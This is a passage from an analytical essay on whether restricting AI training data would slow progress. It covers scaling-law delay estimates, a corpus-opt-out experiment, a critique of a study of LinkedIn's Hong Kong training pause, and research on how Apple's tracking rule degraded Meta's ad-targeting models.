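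Even if data contributed more than three times as much as model design, withholding data might not be a powerful way to slow AI, because developers gained mainly by choosing better from pages they could already obtain. Most of the later corpora are selections from the same source, Common Crawl. The 2019 corpus held about nine billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. By 2025, the makers of public corpora were training classifiers to predict which pages would improve a model.

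Developers can still use those selection methods when access is restricted. Suppose a developer's filter keeps the best tenth of a crawl, and a new rule removes a random tenth of all pages. The developer can restore the original volume by lowering the filter's standard slightly, so that it keeps a ninth of the remaining pages. If the rule removed nine-tenths of the pages instead, the developer would have to keep every remaining page to restore that volume.

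The models in this experiment were also tiny, and the largest training run used about a nine-millionth of the compute in the worked example. Small models have little capacity to spare for poor text, so they benefit greatly from careful selection. Large models can absorb more poor text and need far more text overall. The volume of data might therefore matter more for frontier models than the experiment suggests, which would make restricting access more effective.

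The experiment also did not cover data that experts make for a particular developer. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay revised in February 2026, argues that such data almost certainly improves the best models, because companies would not otherwise spend billions of dollars a year on it. The essay does not estimate how much the data improves them.

### Models trained on restricted text

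More direct evidence comes from models trained on text that complies with a restriction. *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (2025) tested the effect of honoring websites' instructions to AI crawlers. Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues started from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, and removed every page whose site blocked AI crawlers as of January 2025, which took out 8 percent of the tokens. They then trained one model with 1.5 billion parameters on the compliant text and an identical one on the full collection.

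On ten tests of general knowledge and reasoning, the compliant model averaged 42.8 percent and the other model 42.5 percent. Fan and colleagues also trained a model without pages from 1,158 news publishers, which removed about another 4 percent of the tokens. That model averaged 42.6 percent and did no worse on questions about recent changes to facts or about political claims, where news articles might be expected to help.

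These results are weaker evidence than they look. The compliant model's small lead came from a single test, Winogrande, on which it scored 57.5 percent against 52.2. On the other nine tests, its average was slightly lower, at 41.1 percent against 41.4. Both models scored about 20 percent on CommonsenseQA, no better than guessing among its five options, so that test can't show what the missing pages would have taught.

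The comparison also leaves out the effect of having less data. Every model trained on 100 billion tokens, so the compliant model's text differed in content but not in amount. Removing these sites had little effect on general knowledge at this scale, but the experiment did not test what would happen to a developer that had already used all the text it could find.

The compliant model did perform noticeably worse on questions about facts from tables, lists and databases, and at spotting claims altered to mislead it. Fan and colleagues suggest that scientific and biomedical pages contain many of the structured facts, while news articles help a model spot false claims.

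Fan and colleagues used a different method for biomedical knowledge. They took a model trained only on compliant text and continued its training in two ways, either with more compliant text alone or with the blocked medical sites mixed in. The version without the medical sites did noticeably worse on medical questions. This method takes less compute than training two models from scratch, but they treat it as an approximation. It measures what a model gains from seeing the medical pages late in training, which may differ from what it would gain by seeing them throughout.

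A requirement to use only licensed text would remove far more than 8 percent. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) contains eight terabytes of public domain and openly licensed text, or about two trillion tokens at four bytes per token. If the trillion-parameter model had only this text to learn from, it would lose 87 percent of its 15 trillion tokens, slightly more than a larger model could offset even under the refit. By the equation, the model's loss would rise by 0.034 with the refit and 0.064 with the published constants, several times the effect of halving the data.

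That calculation describes a severe case. A developer could buy licenses for other text, and the Common Pile is one team's collection, which doesn't include everything that is openly licensed. But the equation assumes that the remaining text resembles what the developer lost. Public domain text is often old or official, so a model limited to open text would probably miss much recent journalism and commercial writing, which the equation doesn't account for.

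### Losing a share of the data and losing the only source

The difference between news and medicine in Fan and colleagues' results suggests that the effect of a restriction depends on whether it removes a random share of the data or the only source on a subject. If a random tenth of the web is removed, most facts still appear in the rest, and the model gets slightly worse at everything. The scaling law describes this case well. But if the only detailed source on a rare disease is removed, the model can lose most of its information about that disease and perform as well as before on everything else.

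News is easy to replace because other sites repeat it. Fan and colleagues searched the full and compliant versions of their corpus for documents that shared a run of 50 words with *New York Times* articles. Such documents made up 0.354 percent of the full version and still made up 0.267 percent of the compliant one, largely because other sites had republished the text. Even when a newspaper's articles have no copies online, many other outlets may have covered the same events.

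Average loss can hide the effect of withdrawing a unique source. If a subject makes up one-thousandth of the text used to measure loss, and withdrawing the best source on it raises the loss on those passages by 0.5, the average rises by only 0.0005. Under the published constants, halving all the data would raise the average 36 times as much. Someone looking only at the average would conclude that the restriction had done almost nothing, even though the model might have become useless to specialists in that subject.

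To find out whether a source is replaceable, a researcher can train one model without it and another without an equally large random sample, then test both on general tasks and on the source's subject. If the model trained without the source does clearly worse on that subject, the remaining text did not contain a good substitute. If both do equally well, the source probably contributed only additional volume. The result applies only to the corpus tested, since a developer with private medical records, for example, may not need the blocked medical sites.

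A broad opt-out by thousands of ordinary websites may therefore remove many tokens but little knowledge. A few specialist publishers who withdrew their data together could remove far fewer tokens and still weaken a model's performance in their field more, though this would probably not slow AI in general.

### Turning a change in loss into compute and months

To estimate delay, a policymaker must convert the lost capability into time. One method is to estimate how much extra computing would offset the missing data, and then how long developers usually take to save that much computing through greater efficiency. If efficiency doubles every T months, a restriction that multiplies the required computing by k causes a delay of T × log<sub>2</sub>(k) months. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* cites estimates that imply a doubling every eight months (Epoch AI) or every six months (Dario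 Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive).

Another method divides the added loss by the rate at which loss has been falling. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated that rate from figures OpenAI published for 13 of its models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. The table applies both methods to the withdrawal of half the data.

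| Rate of progress | Delay with the 2024 refit | Delay with the published 2022 constants |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency doubles every 6 to 8 months | 2 to 3 months | 13 to 18 months |
| OpenAI's loss falls by 0.022 a year | 5 months | 10 months |
| OpenAI's loss falls by 0.156 a year | 3 weeks | 6 weeks |

The estimated delay from the same restriction on the same model therefore ranges from three weeks to a year and a half. The broad licensing duty described earlier was meant to cause a delay of at least six months. With the refit, halving the data would cause a shorter delay than that at every rate in the table. Under the efficiency estimates, a six-month delay would require removing between 60 and 65 percent of the data, assuming none of it were replaced.

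The efficiency estimates are disputed. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that Epoch AI's figure mostly reflects two old changes whose benefits grow with scale, and that Amodei's probably counts some hardware improvements twice. It puts the gain from better learning algorithms alone at about 30 percent a year. At that rate, offsetting the lost half would take a year with the refit and nearly six years with the published constants. But developers also buy more hardware. If a company's computing grows fourfold each year, the rate at which Epoch AI estimates Anthropic's spending on computing grows, and its efficiency doubles every six to eight months, the delays in the first row of the table shrink by about half.

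OpenAI's loss figures have a different weakness, because the company measured them on its own code, while the Chinchilla equation describes other text. A change of 0.01 in one may not be equivalent to a change of 0.01 in the other. Figures from different companies are hard to compare even on identical text. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) points out that Anthropic's models break text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do, which lowers their loss per token.

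It is also unclear whether OpenAI's recent pace will continue. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) attributes the faster fall to OpenAI catching up after two years of failing to scale up pre-training, with a model released around March 2026 that put two years of research into practice at once. If that is right, a forecast for 2028 that uses the 2026 rate will underestimate the delay.

The last step, estimating what a model can do from its loss, is the least certain. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) argues that loss is a good measure of progress because most AI methods draw on abilities that come from learning to predict a very large body of data. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), OpenAI's figures put the loss of GPT-3.5 at about 0.99, GPT-4 at about 0.91, and a model that began to produce groundbreaking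 results in mathematics at about 0.76. If small differences in loss separate such different models, an increase of 0.018 could matter.

But models can also improve greatly with almost no change in loss. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the loss of OpenAI's models barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and concludes that nearly all the company's progress in that period came from post-training and reasoning. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

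Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss remains useful for forecasting how strong a model will be at the end of pre-training. But loss does not reflect the reinforcement learning that follows, so a developer that loses access to web text might make up for it in post-training and release an equally capable model on time. A ban on selling expert-made data might leave pre-training loss unchanged but make the finished model worse at the work the experts would have taught it, so a regulator would have to test finished models on that work.

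## LinkedIn's Hong Kong training ban as a natural experiment

The estimates so far come from formulas and from models that researchers trained for the purpose. In a natural experiment, a real event changes conditions for one group but not for a similar one, so researchers can compare the two. From October 2024 to November 2025, the professional networking site LinkedIn did not train its generative AI models on data from members in Hong Kong, while members in Singapore had no such protection. Four business-school researchers compared the two cities and concluded that the restriction made it harder for Hong Kong employers to find and keep workers, but their evidence that LinkedIn's models caused the change is weak.

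### Difference-in-differences

The researchers used difference-in-differences, which compares the change over time in an affected group with the change in an unaffected one. Suppose City A bans a company from training on local data and City B does not. The table shows how long the average job posting stays online in each city.

| | Before the ban | After the ban | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| City A (ban) | 30 days | 36 days | +6 days |
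| City B (no ban) | 28 days | 31 days | +3 days |

After the ban, postings stayed up six days longer in City A, but they also stayed up three days longer in City B, perhaps because hiring slowed across the region. Subtracting City B's change from City A's puts the effect of the ban at (36 − 30) − (31 − 28) = 3 days.

City A's higher starting point does not matter, because the method compares changes. But the result depends on the assumption, which economists call parallel trends, that City A's figure would also have risen by three days without the ban. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the ban, so researchers usually check whether the two cities' figures moved together before it. That check can't detect an event that hits one city at the same time as the ban. If a large employer in City A collapsed that month and that alone added three days, the calculation would still give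 three days even though the ban had no effect.

### How LinkedIn's policy changed

The study of LinkedIn dates the start of training on member data to August 2024, but the public record is less exact. In September, 404 Media's *LinkedIn Is Training AI on User Data Before Updating Its Terms* reported that members had found a new setting for generative AI and that the company had not yet changed its terms. LinkedIn changed its privacy policy in the middle of that month.

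On October 3, Hong Kong's privacy regulator, the Office of the Privacy Commissioner for Personal Data (PCPD), questioned whether LinkedIn's default setting allowing AI training on members' data reflected users' choices (*Privacy Commissioner’s Office Reminds Users of LinkedIn to Beware of the Use*, 2024). LinkedIn stopped training on Hong Kong members' data as of October 11, according to *Privacy Commissioner’s Office Welcomes LinkedIn’s Pause* (2024). The "ban" was therefore a pause that LinkedIn adopted under pressure. The PCPD did not announce any requirement to withdraw or retrain models already trained on Hong Kong data.

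LinkedIn and the PCPD discussed the plan until April 2025, and the PCPD announced the restart in *LinkedIn Will Commence Using Users’ Personal Data for Training Generative AI Models* (2025). From November 3, 2025, LinkedIn could again train on the profiles and public posts of Hong Kong members who had not opted out. The same policy took effect that day in the European Union, Switzerland and Canada.

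### The comparison with Singapore

*When Assurance Undermines Intelligence* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2025) uses data from Revelio Labs, which combines résumés with job postings. Revelio says its data covers 76 percent of the labor force in Hong Kong and 83 percent in Singapore. Both cities are financial centers where professionals work largely in English and often move between them. In October 2024, LinkedIn had about 3.7 million users in Hong Kong and 4.7 million in Singapore, and nearly half of the users in each city were between 25 and 34.

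The researchers fitted this equation to monthly data for each firm:

Y<sub>i,t</sub> = β<sub>0</sub> + β<sub>1</sub>(Treat<sub>i</sub> × Post<sub>t</sub>) + u<sub>i</sub> + τ<sub>t</sub> + ε<sub>i,t</sub>

Y is an outcome, such as the number of employees who left firm i in month t. Treat is 1 for firms in Hong Kong and 0 for firms in Singapore, and Post is 1 after the pause began. u<sub>i</sub> controls for lasting differences between firms, τ<sub>t</sub> controls for whatever affected both cities in a given month, and ε is the remaining error. The coefficient β<sub>1</sub> is the difference-in-differences estimate.

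In the current version of the study, turnover in Hong Kong rose by about 15 percent relative to Singapore. Job postings stayed up 3.4 days longer, an increase of 11 percent, and the rate at which employers matched postings with new hires fell by 5.7 percent. Wages fell by about 2 percent. Average job tenure fell by 3.8 days, against a mean of 573 days.

Some of these estimates differ greatly from those in an earlier version, which covered 12,901 firms from six months before October 11, 2024 to six months after. The percentages for the earlier version compare each effect with the average across both cities.

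| Outcome | Earlier version | Current version |
|---|---|---|
| Employees leaving | +17% | About +15% |
| Time a posting stays up | +9.8 days (26%) | +3.4 days (11%) |
| Postings matched with a new hire | −57% | −5.7% |
| Average tenure | −3.4 days (0.6%) | −3.8 days (0.7%) |

The two matching figures are not strictly comparable, because the earlier one is based on the number of matched postings per firm and the current one is a rate. But a fall of more than half would have been an extraordinary effect for a pause in training, and the estimate for posting time also shrank by almost two-thirds.

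It is also hard to tell from these outcomes whether matching got worse. In the earlier version, Hong Kong firms both lost more people and hired more from outside. Chen and colleagues interpret this as instability, but people also change jobs more often when good openings are easy to find. They cite research in which professional networks increased mobility by showing workers more outside options, so a better LinkedIn could also raise turnover. The fall in tenure adds little independent evidence, because every new hire starts at zero days and lowers the average.

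The earlier version also estimated the cost of the fall in tenure. It multiplied Hong Kong's 3.5 million workers by 0.55 percent, the fall in tenure relative to a typical 21-month job, to get 19,250 extra departures a year, with replacement costs of $1.11 billion to $1.49 billion. But that percentage measures how much shorter jobs became, not the share of workers who leave. If jobs last 21 months on average, about two million end each year, and shortening them all by 0.55 percent adds about 11,000 departures.

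### Small firms and different occupations

The effects were larger at smaller firms. In the earlier version, tenure fell by 3.4 days at a firm of average size, and the estimated change rose by 5.9 days for each standard deviation of size above the average. Tenure also fell more at firms with more junior staff. Chen and colleagues explain that large, established firms depend less on LinkedIn's recommendations because they have recruiters, referral schemes and well-known names.

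That explanation accounts for an effect close to zero at large firms, but the fitted equation implies a reversal. At a firm one standard deviation larger than average, tenure would have risen by about 2.5 days and departures would have fallen. The straight-line formula could be overshooting, or something else could have been happening to large employers in Hong Kong.

Tenure fell most among engineers, by 13.2 days, followed by sales staff at 7.1 days and operations staff at 6.4. Research scientists showed no clear change, and tenure in finance may have risen slightly. The researchers argue that engineering jobs require narrow skills that algorithms identify well, while employers find scientists through specialist networks. This is plausible, but a shift in either city's technology sector would also affect mainly engineers.

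### Tests outside the main comparison

Chen and colleagues also found that when LinkedIn first introduced the training, in August 2024, turnover immediately fell by about a third. If better matching had caused the drop, it should have taken longer. LinkedIn first has to train a model and deploy it, and employers then have to hire people through it. Any fall in turnover would show only after those people had spent some time in their new jobs. Most people who might have resigned in August had found their jobs long before.

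The speed of the August improvement is also inconsistent with the main result. After the pause, the estimated fall in tenure grew from month to month, which the researchers attribute to the model becoming outdated. A gradual decline makes sense for a model that keeps what it has learned but receives no new data. An immediate improvement does not fit that explanation and looks more like a seasonal change or the effect of some other event that month.

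A further test compared European countries and wrongly counted the United Kingdom as a place where LinkedIn kept access to members' data. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) confirmed in *Our statement on changes to LinkedIn AI data policy* (2024) that LinkedIn had suspended training on UK users' data. An update from September 2025 describes the company as about to resume. LinkedIn's general counsel, quoted in ITPro's *LinkedIn backtracks on AI training rules after user backlash*, also said the company was not enabling training on data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK. Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC, 2025) reports that LinkedIn planned to begin training its own generative models on EU members' data in early November 2025.

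Until then, LinkedIn did not train on data from the UK or the EU, so a difference between them cannot measure the effect of training. The comparison is more useful as a placebo test, which compares two groups that received the same treatment. If the difference is similar to the one between Hong Kong and Singapore, the method is detecting something other than the effect of training data.

The researchers also cite reviews of LinkedIn's app. One reviewer complained that the site seemed poor at matching job seekers with suitable openings. Another kept seeing postings after marking them as unwanted, which sounds more like a broken filter than a lack of training data. Reviews can show that users disliked their recommendations, but users cannot tell which data trained the model.

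### Whether the pause reached the job-matching models

The study had no data on the quality of LinkedIn's recommendations. It links a change in data policy to changes in employment and assumes that the matching models got worse in between. That assumption holds only if the pause covered those models, and LinkedIn's wording suggests that it did not.

Members could switch off a setting called "Use my data for training content creation AI models". The PCPD likewise described the paused use as training generative models "for content creation". Tech.co's *How to Stop LinkedIn From Using Your Data* (2025) quotes a LinkedIn support page that directed members to a separate objection form to keep their data out of generative models that do not generate content, or out of other machine learning models. A model that ranks jobs belongs in one of those two groups.

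LinkedIn's European privacy policy had a similar restriction. *LinkedIn shares data with Microsoft and its subsidiaries to train AI models* (Sifaoui, Naidu and Schneider, 2025) compares the policy before and after November 3, 2025, and shows that LinkedIn removed a clause ruling out the use of personal data to train AI systems for content creation.

LinkedIn's technical papers describe matching models that predict members' behavior, whereas a content-creation model drafts a post or a message. 360Brew, a large model for ranking and recommendation, uses a member's profile and past activity to predict whether the member will apply for a particular job. *360Brew* (2025) lists job applications among the model's training data. *Semantic Search At LinkedIn* (2026) describes another model, trained on logs of members' actions to predict whether they would click on a job, apply for it or dismiss it.

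Chen and colleagues state that LinkedIn's generative models served both content and job recommendation, citing the company's engineering posts. Those posts describe how LinkedIn builds its recommendation and search systems, but they do not establish that the company removed Hong Kong members from those systems' training data in October 2024.

In the researchers' favor, content-generating models can affect hiring too. In a notice quoted by Social Media Today, LinkedIn told members that its generative features could help employers find and reach them more easily. JD Supra's *LinkedIn's New Generative-AI Policy* explains that, under the November 2025 terms, the data for these models included résumés and answers to employers' screening questions. If employers use such a feature to write to candidates, a worse model might bring fewer replies. But that mechanism is narrower than the one in the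 study, and it is hard to see how worse messages would make people leave jobs they already had.

### How much one city's data could matter

Even if the pause did cover job matching, Hong Kong accounts for only about 0.3 percent of LinkedIn's membership. It has 3.7 million users, and ZenML's *AI-Powered Semantic Job Search at Scale* (2025) puts the site's total at 1.2 billion.

*Semantic Search At LinkedIn* reports that increasing the training data by 28 percent raised the model's accuracy, measured by AUROC, by 0.39 percent. AUROC is the probability that the model ranks a job the member clicked on above one the member did not. If AUROC rises with the logarithm of the amount of data, removing that 0.3 percent of the data would lower it by roughly 0.005 percent.

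Data from Hong Kong is probably more useful than average for serving users there, because it contains local employers, job titles and salaries. Recent data matters too. The same engineers gained 1.48 percent by using fresher data and balancing the types of example. They gained more, 4.04 percent, by giving the model more text about each member, such as headlines and past positions, and a further 2.03 percent by giving it the member's recent activity. The model can still use this information to make recommendations during a pause in training, so a model that had learned from other cities could read a Hong Kong member's profile and suggest suitable jobs.

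Chen and colleagues reply that rules on cross-border data limit LinkedIn's ability to use Singapore's data or models in Hong Kong. If Hong Kong had its own model, losing local data would be far more serious. But their source for these limits is a general article about transferring data between countries, and LinkedIn's own account suggests that it adds regional data to shared models. In a statement quoted in Bloomberg Law's *LinkedIn Returns to Training AI Models on EU and UK Users’ Data* (2025), the company describes "expanding the training data for our generative AI models to these new regions".

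The effects in the study are also large compared with the gains LinkedIn makes when it deliberately improves its matching. One change described in *LiGNN* (2024) raised job-ranking accuracy by 6.8 percent but the number of qualified applicants by only 0.4 percent. A later system, JUDE, which uses language models to represent jobs and members, increased qualified applications by 2.07 percent. According to ZenML's *JUDE* (2025), this was the largest improvement the team had seen from a single model change.

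Applications also come several steps before hires, and hires come before resignations, so an effect on applications would normally shrink by the time it reached turnover. For the study to be right, losing a small share of the training data would have to change turnover by about 15 percent, seven times as much as LinkedIn's best model change altered applications. Company tests compare users within the same market, so they can miss effects on the whole market. That could explain part of the gap, but probably not all of it.

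LinkedIn could settle the question by training two copies of a ranking model, one with its Hong Kong logs and one without, and comparing how well they predict what Hong Kong members click on next.

### One city and many possible causes

The large number of firms makes the results look more precise than they are. All the Hong Kong firms share one economy and came under the pause on the same day, so the study effectively compares one treated city with one comparison city. The statistical tests are convincing evidence that Hong Kong and Singapore diverged after October 2024, but not that the pause was the cause, since anything else that changed in only one of the cities around then would produce the same pattern.

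If the pause harmed matching in Hong Kong, turnover there should have diverged from turnover in other places as well as in Singapore. When Chen and colleagues added more control countries, the estimated effect on turnover shrank from 0.0020 to 0.0002, or from a 15 percent increase to about 1.5 percent on the same base. Turnover in Singapore must therefore have moved differently from turnover in the added countries, and most of the original gap may reflect events in Singapore.

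The researchers also ran a synthetic control test, which compares Hong Kong with a weighted combination of countries chosen to follow its path as closely as possible before the pause. Any gap that opens afterwards is the estimated effect. For turnover, the p-value was 0.0995, meaning that a gap at least this large would occur about 10 percent of the time if the pause had no effect. This is just within the loosest common significance threshold of 10 percent, but not the usual 5 percent.

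Their better reply is that LinkedIn's training in Hong Kong started, stopped and then resumed. A recession or a change in immigration rules might coincide with the pause, but would be unlikely to reverse on the day training resumed. They report that the outcomes moved in the expected direction at each change. This pattern can be persuasive even with a single city, if the dates are right and nothing else changes on them.

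Neither condition clearly holds. The date of the first change is uncertain, and the response to it came too fast. Sifaoui and colleagues record that LinkedIn also expanded its data sharing with Microsoft, its parent company, on the last date. Comparing Hong Kong with Singapore removes the effect of that expansion only if it affected members in both cities equally.

Chen and colleagues also found no significant difference in trends before the pause, which supports the comparison with Singapore but doesn't rule out the effect of something else that began in October. They argue that their estimates are a lower bound, because employers could still use other recruitment sites such as JobsDB. This is true only if LinkedIn caused the change. If it did not, the true effect could be smaller than the estimate, or zero.

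### What the result could show about frontier AI

If the researchers are right about the cause, the study measures the value of fresh, local behavioral data to one service. LinkedIn would have lost current information about which jobs people in Hong Kong were applying for, making its recommendations less useful to them. Similar losses could affect other services that predict what users will do next, such as the advertising systems that Apple's tracking rule disrupted.

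General capability depends much less on this kind of data. LinkedIn's engineers built their job-search model by training an open-source language model of 1.7 billion parameters on members' actions. The model's ability to understand a résumé or a job description came from its earlier training, which the pause in Hong Kong did not affect. The training on members' actions added information about which jobs they tend to choose, which would not help a frontier model write software or prove a theorem.

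The study's outcomes also cannot be converted into a delay in AI progress. A job posting that stays up 3.4 days longer does not correspond to any known increase in loss or in the compute needed to offset it, so the methods for estimating months of lost progress cannot be applied. Frontier developers also collect behavioral data, such as conversations with chatbots. A rule that cut off those conversations in one city might leave an assistant less familiar with local needs, but the developer could still use conversations from everywhere else to improve its general skills.

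## What tracking limits and shorter search logs did to prediction systems

LinkedIn's pause affected a small share of a worldwide dataset and may never have reached the models that match people with jobs. Apple's tracking rule of April 2021 is a better test of how losing data affects a prediction system, because advertising models clearly depended on the data the rule cut off. Meta's models became worse at finding likely customers, though estimates of the damage range from 7.5 to 37 percent, partly because researchers measured different things. But economists found little loss of quality when search engines kept their logs for less time.

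### How an advertising model learns

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, asks advertisers to choose a goal for each campaign, such as clicks or purchases, so that it can show the ad to people likely to respond that way. *Estimating the Value of Offsite Tracking Data to Advertisers* (Wernerfelt, Tuchman and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an advertiser that wants people to like its Facebook page. If only women like the page, showing the ad equally to men and women wastes the money spent on men. Meta instead uses the first responses to train a model that predicts who will like the page, then shows the ad mainly to those people.

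Each person who sees the ad becomes a training example. The model's inputs are what Meta knows about the person, such as how long they spend on Instagram. The label is the outcome the model learns to predict, in this case a like. Likes and clicks are first-party data, which Meta collects on its own services.

Most advertisers care more about sales, which usually happen in a seller's own app or on its website. Sellers therefore install code from Meta that reports purchases to the company. An early draft of the same study, *Estimating the Value of Offsite Data to Advertisers on Meta* (2022), describes how Meta shows an ad to some users, sees who buys the product, trains a model on the results, then shows the ad to new users and trains the model again.

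Few people who see an ad buy anything, so purchase labels are scarce even when tracking works. Meta advises advertisers not to optimize for purchases unless they expect at least 50 a week, and Wernerfelt and colleagues estimated that 63 percent of campaigns fell short of that. For one of those campaigns, losing a few dozen purchase reports could leave Meta with very little evidence about who wants the product.

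### From the prompt to a worse prediction

Every iPhone has an identifier for advertisers, a code that apps could once read by default. Since iOS 14.5, a policy called App Tracking Transparency (ATT) has required apps to ask before reading it, with a prompt requesting permission to track the user's activity across other companies' apps and websites. Suppose a user refuses and later sees an ad for shoes on Facebook.

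1. The user taps the ad, which opens the shoe seller's app, and buys a pair.
2. The seller records the sale but can no longer send Meta an identifier that links the buyer to the person who saw the ad.
3. Meta knows that this person tapped the ad, but not that they bought the shoes. The training example has no label, or wrongly counts as a failure.
4. With fewer correct labels, the next version of the model is worse at telling buyers from people who only tap on ads.
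5. Meta shows later ads to people who are less likely to buy, so the advertiser has to pay for more views to make each sale.

A refusal also removes some of the model's inputs, such as which other apps the person uses. *Evaluating The Impact of Privacy Regulation on E-Commerce Firms* (Aridor, Che and colleagues, 2024) attributes the decline in targeting to both losses. It cites reports that 80 to 85 percent of users who saw the prompt refused, but industry reports cited in *Privacy Regulation and Targeted Advertising* (Aridor and Che, 2024) put refusals at up to 66 percent.

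Meta still received purchase labels from Android phones, web browsers and iPhone users who agreed to tracking. For users who refused, it estimated the purchases it could no longer see ("modeled" conversions). Apple offered a replacement that gives advertising platforms delayed reports about groups of users. *Challenges and approaches to privacy preserving post-click conversion prediction* (2022) proposes filling in the missing individual labels using signals that a platform records after it ranks the ads.

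### Three measures of the damage

The missing labels make the damage hard to measure. If Meta records fewer purchases, the drop may include both lost sales and sales it could no longer track. Aridor and colleagues found that the cost per recorded purchase rose by about 50 percent, but that figure combines the two.

They therefore measured clicks instead, which Meta could still count accurately. From data on 2,220 firms, mostly online shops, they used those that had run both campaigns aimed at purchases and campaigns aimed at clicks on Meta. Only the purchase campaigns rely heavily on reports from outside Meta. In a difference-in-differences comparison, the click-through rate of the purchase campaigns (the share of views that led to a click) fell by 0.52 percentage points relative to the click campaigns, or 37.1 percent of the 1.4 percent baseline.

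In Aridor and Che's simple before-and-after comparison, the click-through rate of purchase ads fell by only 7.7 percent, not 37 percent. If the same baseline applies, that is about 0.11 percentage points, and most of the gap appeared because the click campaigns improved.

One explanation is that Meta kept improving its algorithms and the purchase campaigns didn't benefit. This would be a real harm caused by the rule. But if Meta responded to the rule by putting more effort into click campaigns, the rule also changed the comparison group, and the 37 percent figure is too high.

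Wernerfelt and colleagues avoided this problem by running a randomized experiment on live campaigns for one week in the fall of 2021. Two of the four researchers worked at Meta, which could review the paper for confidential information but could not block its findings. For each of 70,909 purchase campaigns, Meta showed ads as usual to people likely to buy in 5 percent of the audience, and to people likely to click in another 5 percent. In both groups, it withheld the ad from a random tenth of users so the researchers could estimate how many customers bought only because of the ad.

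When Meta optimized for purchases, the median cost of gaining one of these extra customers was $38.16. At the median loss of effectiveness, optimizing for clicks raised that cost by 31 percent, to $49.93. Spending $1,000 therefore gained about 20 extra customers with click labels, 24 percent fewer than the 26 gained with purchase labels. Small advertisers lost more than large ones.

This experiment comes closest to isolating the value of a label because it changed what the model predicted and left its inputs largely unchanged. Some of those inputs still drew on purchase data from outside Meta, so removing all of that data would probably do more harm. However, 24 percent may overstate the effect of Apple's rule. Aridor and colleagues point out that Meta could still optimize for purchases after the rule, using its remaining labels. The experiment also gave Meta's engineers no time to develop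 a better substitute.

In a third study, *Have I Seen you Before?*, Cecere and Lemaire (2024) collected forecasts from a Meta tool that advertisers use to plan campaigns. From March to July 2021, they requested forecasts for 1,032 American audiences, such as men aged 18 to 34 interested in games, and compared each audience on iPhones with the same audience on Android. After the rule, Meta predicted 7.5 percent fewer actions (clicks or app installations) per view on iPhones relative to Android.

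| Study | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Aridor and colleagues | Purchase campaigns and click campaigns by the same advertisers, September 2020 to October 2022 | 37.1% lower click-through rate |
| Wernerfelt and colleagues | The same campaigns with purchase labels and with click labels, one week in fall 2021 | 24% fewer extra customers per dollar |
| Cecere and Lemaire | Meta's forecasts for the same audiences on iPhones and Android, March to July 2021 | 7.5% fewer actions per view |

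The forecasts probably show the smallest effect because they average over all iPhone users, including those who accepted tracking or had not yet updated their phones. They also include ads aimed at clicks, which need no labels from outside Meta. The effect was larger for app installations, and it grew as more people updated.

Cecere and Lemaire also found that the price of a thousand views on iPhones fell by 10 percent relative to Android. If advertisers paid 10 percent less for views that produced 7.5 percent fewer actions, each action on an iPhone would have become about 3 percent cheaper relative to one on Android (0.90/0.925 ≈ 0.97), even though the predictions were worse. Prices were rising overall, so advertisers did not necessarily pay less than before, but Meta may have absorbed part of the loss. The randomized experiment could not detect this because it changed only a small part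 of each campaign and left the wider market as it was.

Aridor and colleagues also estimate that online shops more dependent on Meta lost 39.4 percent of their revenue relative to less dependent ones. Worse advertising seems unlikely to have caused all of this. They counted a shop as dependent if it got more than about 1 percent of its revenue, the median share, from Facebook and Instagram visits. Even at the 95th percentile, the share was only 18 percent.

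These shares understate Meta's role, because they credit a sale only to the last site that sent the customer. Still, Meta's true contribution would have to be many times larger to explain the whole loss. The dependent shops may also have suffered more from other changes in online retail after the pandemic. Aridor and colleagues give a range of 8 to 40 percent, depending on the method, in the 2025 version for *Management Science*.

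### Why the app stores barely changed

Advertising companies predicted that the rule would also harm free apps, which earn money by showing ads. *Did Apple's App Tracking Transparency Framework Harm the App Ecosystem?* (Cheyre, Leyden and colleagues, 2026) compared all the apps in Apple's App Store with those on Google Play over 18 months. The number of new iPhone apps fell sharply just after the rule took effect but recovered within weeks. On average, about 16 percent fewer new apps appeared than the comparison with Google Play would predict, and about 7 percent more apps left the store.

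Cheyre and colleagues conclude that the app market remained stable overall. They call a standardized effect below 0.3 trivial, and theirs was 0.38 for new apps and just under 0.3 for departures. The case for stability therefore depends more on the quick recovery than on the size of the average effect. Developers also used slightly fewer advertising tools and slightly more payment tools, and users' ratings of their apps did not change meaningfully.

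The rule also had little effect on whether apps charged users. Kesler, in *The Impact of Apple's App Tracking Transparency on App Monetization*, examined more than 580,000 iPhone apps. According to the trade publication PPC Land, Kesler found in the July 2026 revision that the rule raised the share of apps with an upfront price by 0.071 percentage points and the share offering in-app purchases by 0.104 points. Before the rule, 11 percent of the apps charged upfront and 22 percent offered in-app purchases.

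These findings are compatible with a large loss of accuracy in Meta's models, because worse predictions reduce the number of apps only indirectly. Advertisers first have to pay less for each view, which lowers the income of developers who show ads. Those developers then have to decide that their apps are no longer worth offering. Many apps do not depend on advertising, and a finished app costs little to keep in the store.

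Kesler's result does not show that developers' advertising income held up, either. A developer who loses a quarter of that income may still earn more from ads than from charging users who expect the app to be free. According to PPC Land, app developers told Britain's competition authority that they had losses of about 25 to 30 percent or more. Cheyre and colleagues had no data on advertisers, advertising revenue or developers' profits. Similarly, the number of AI products on sale would be a poor measure of how a data restriction had affected the models behind them.

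### Whether Meta's systems recovered

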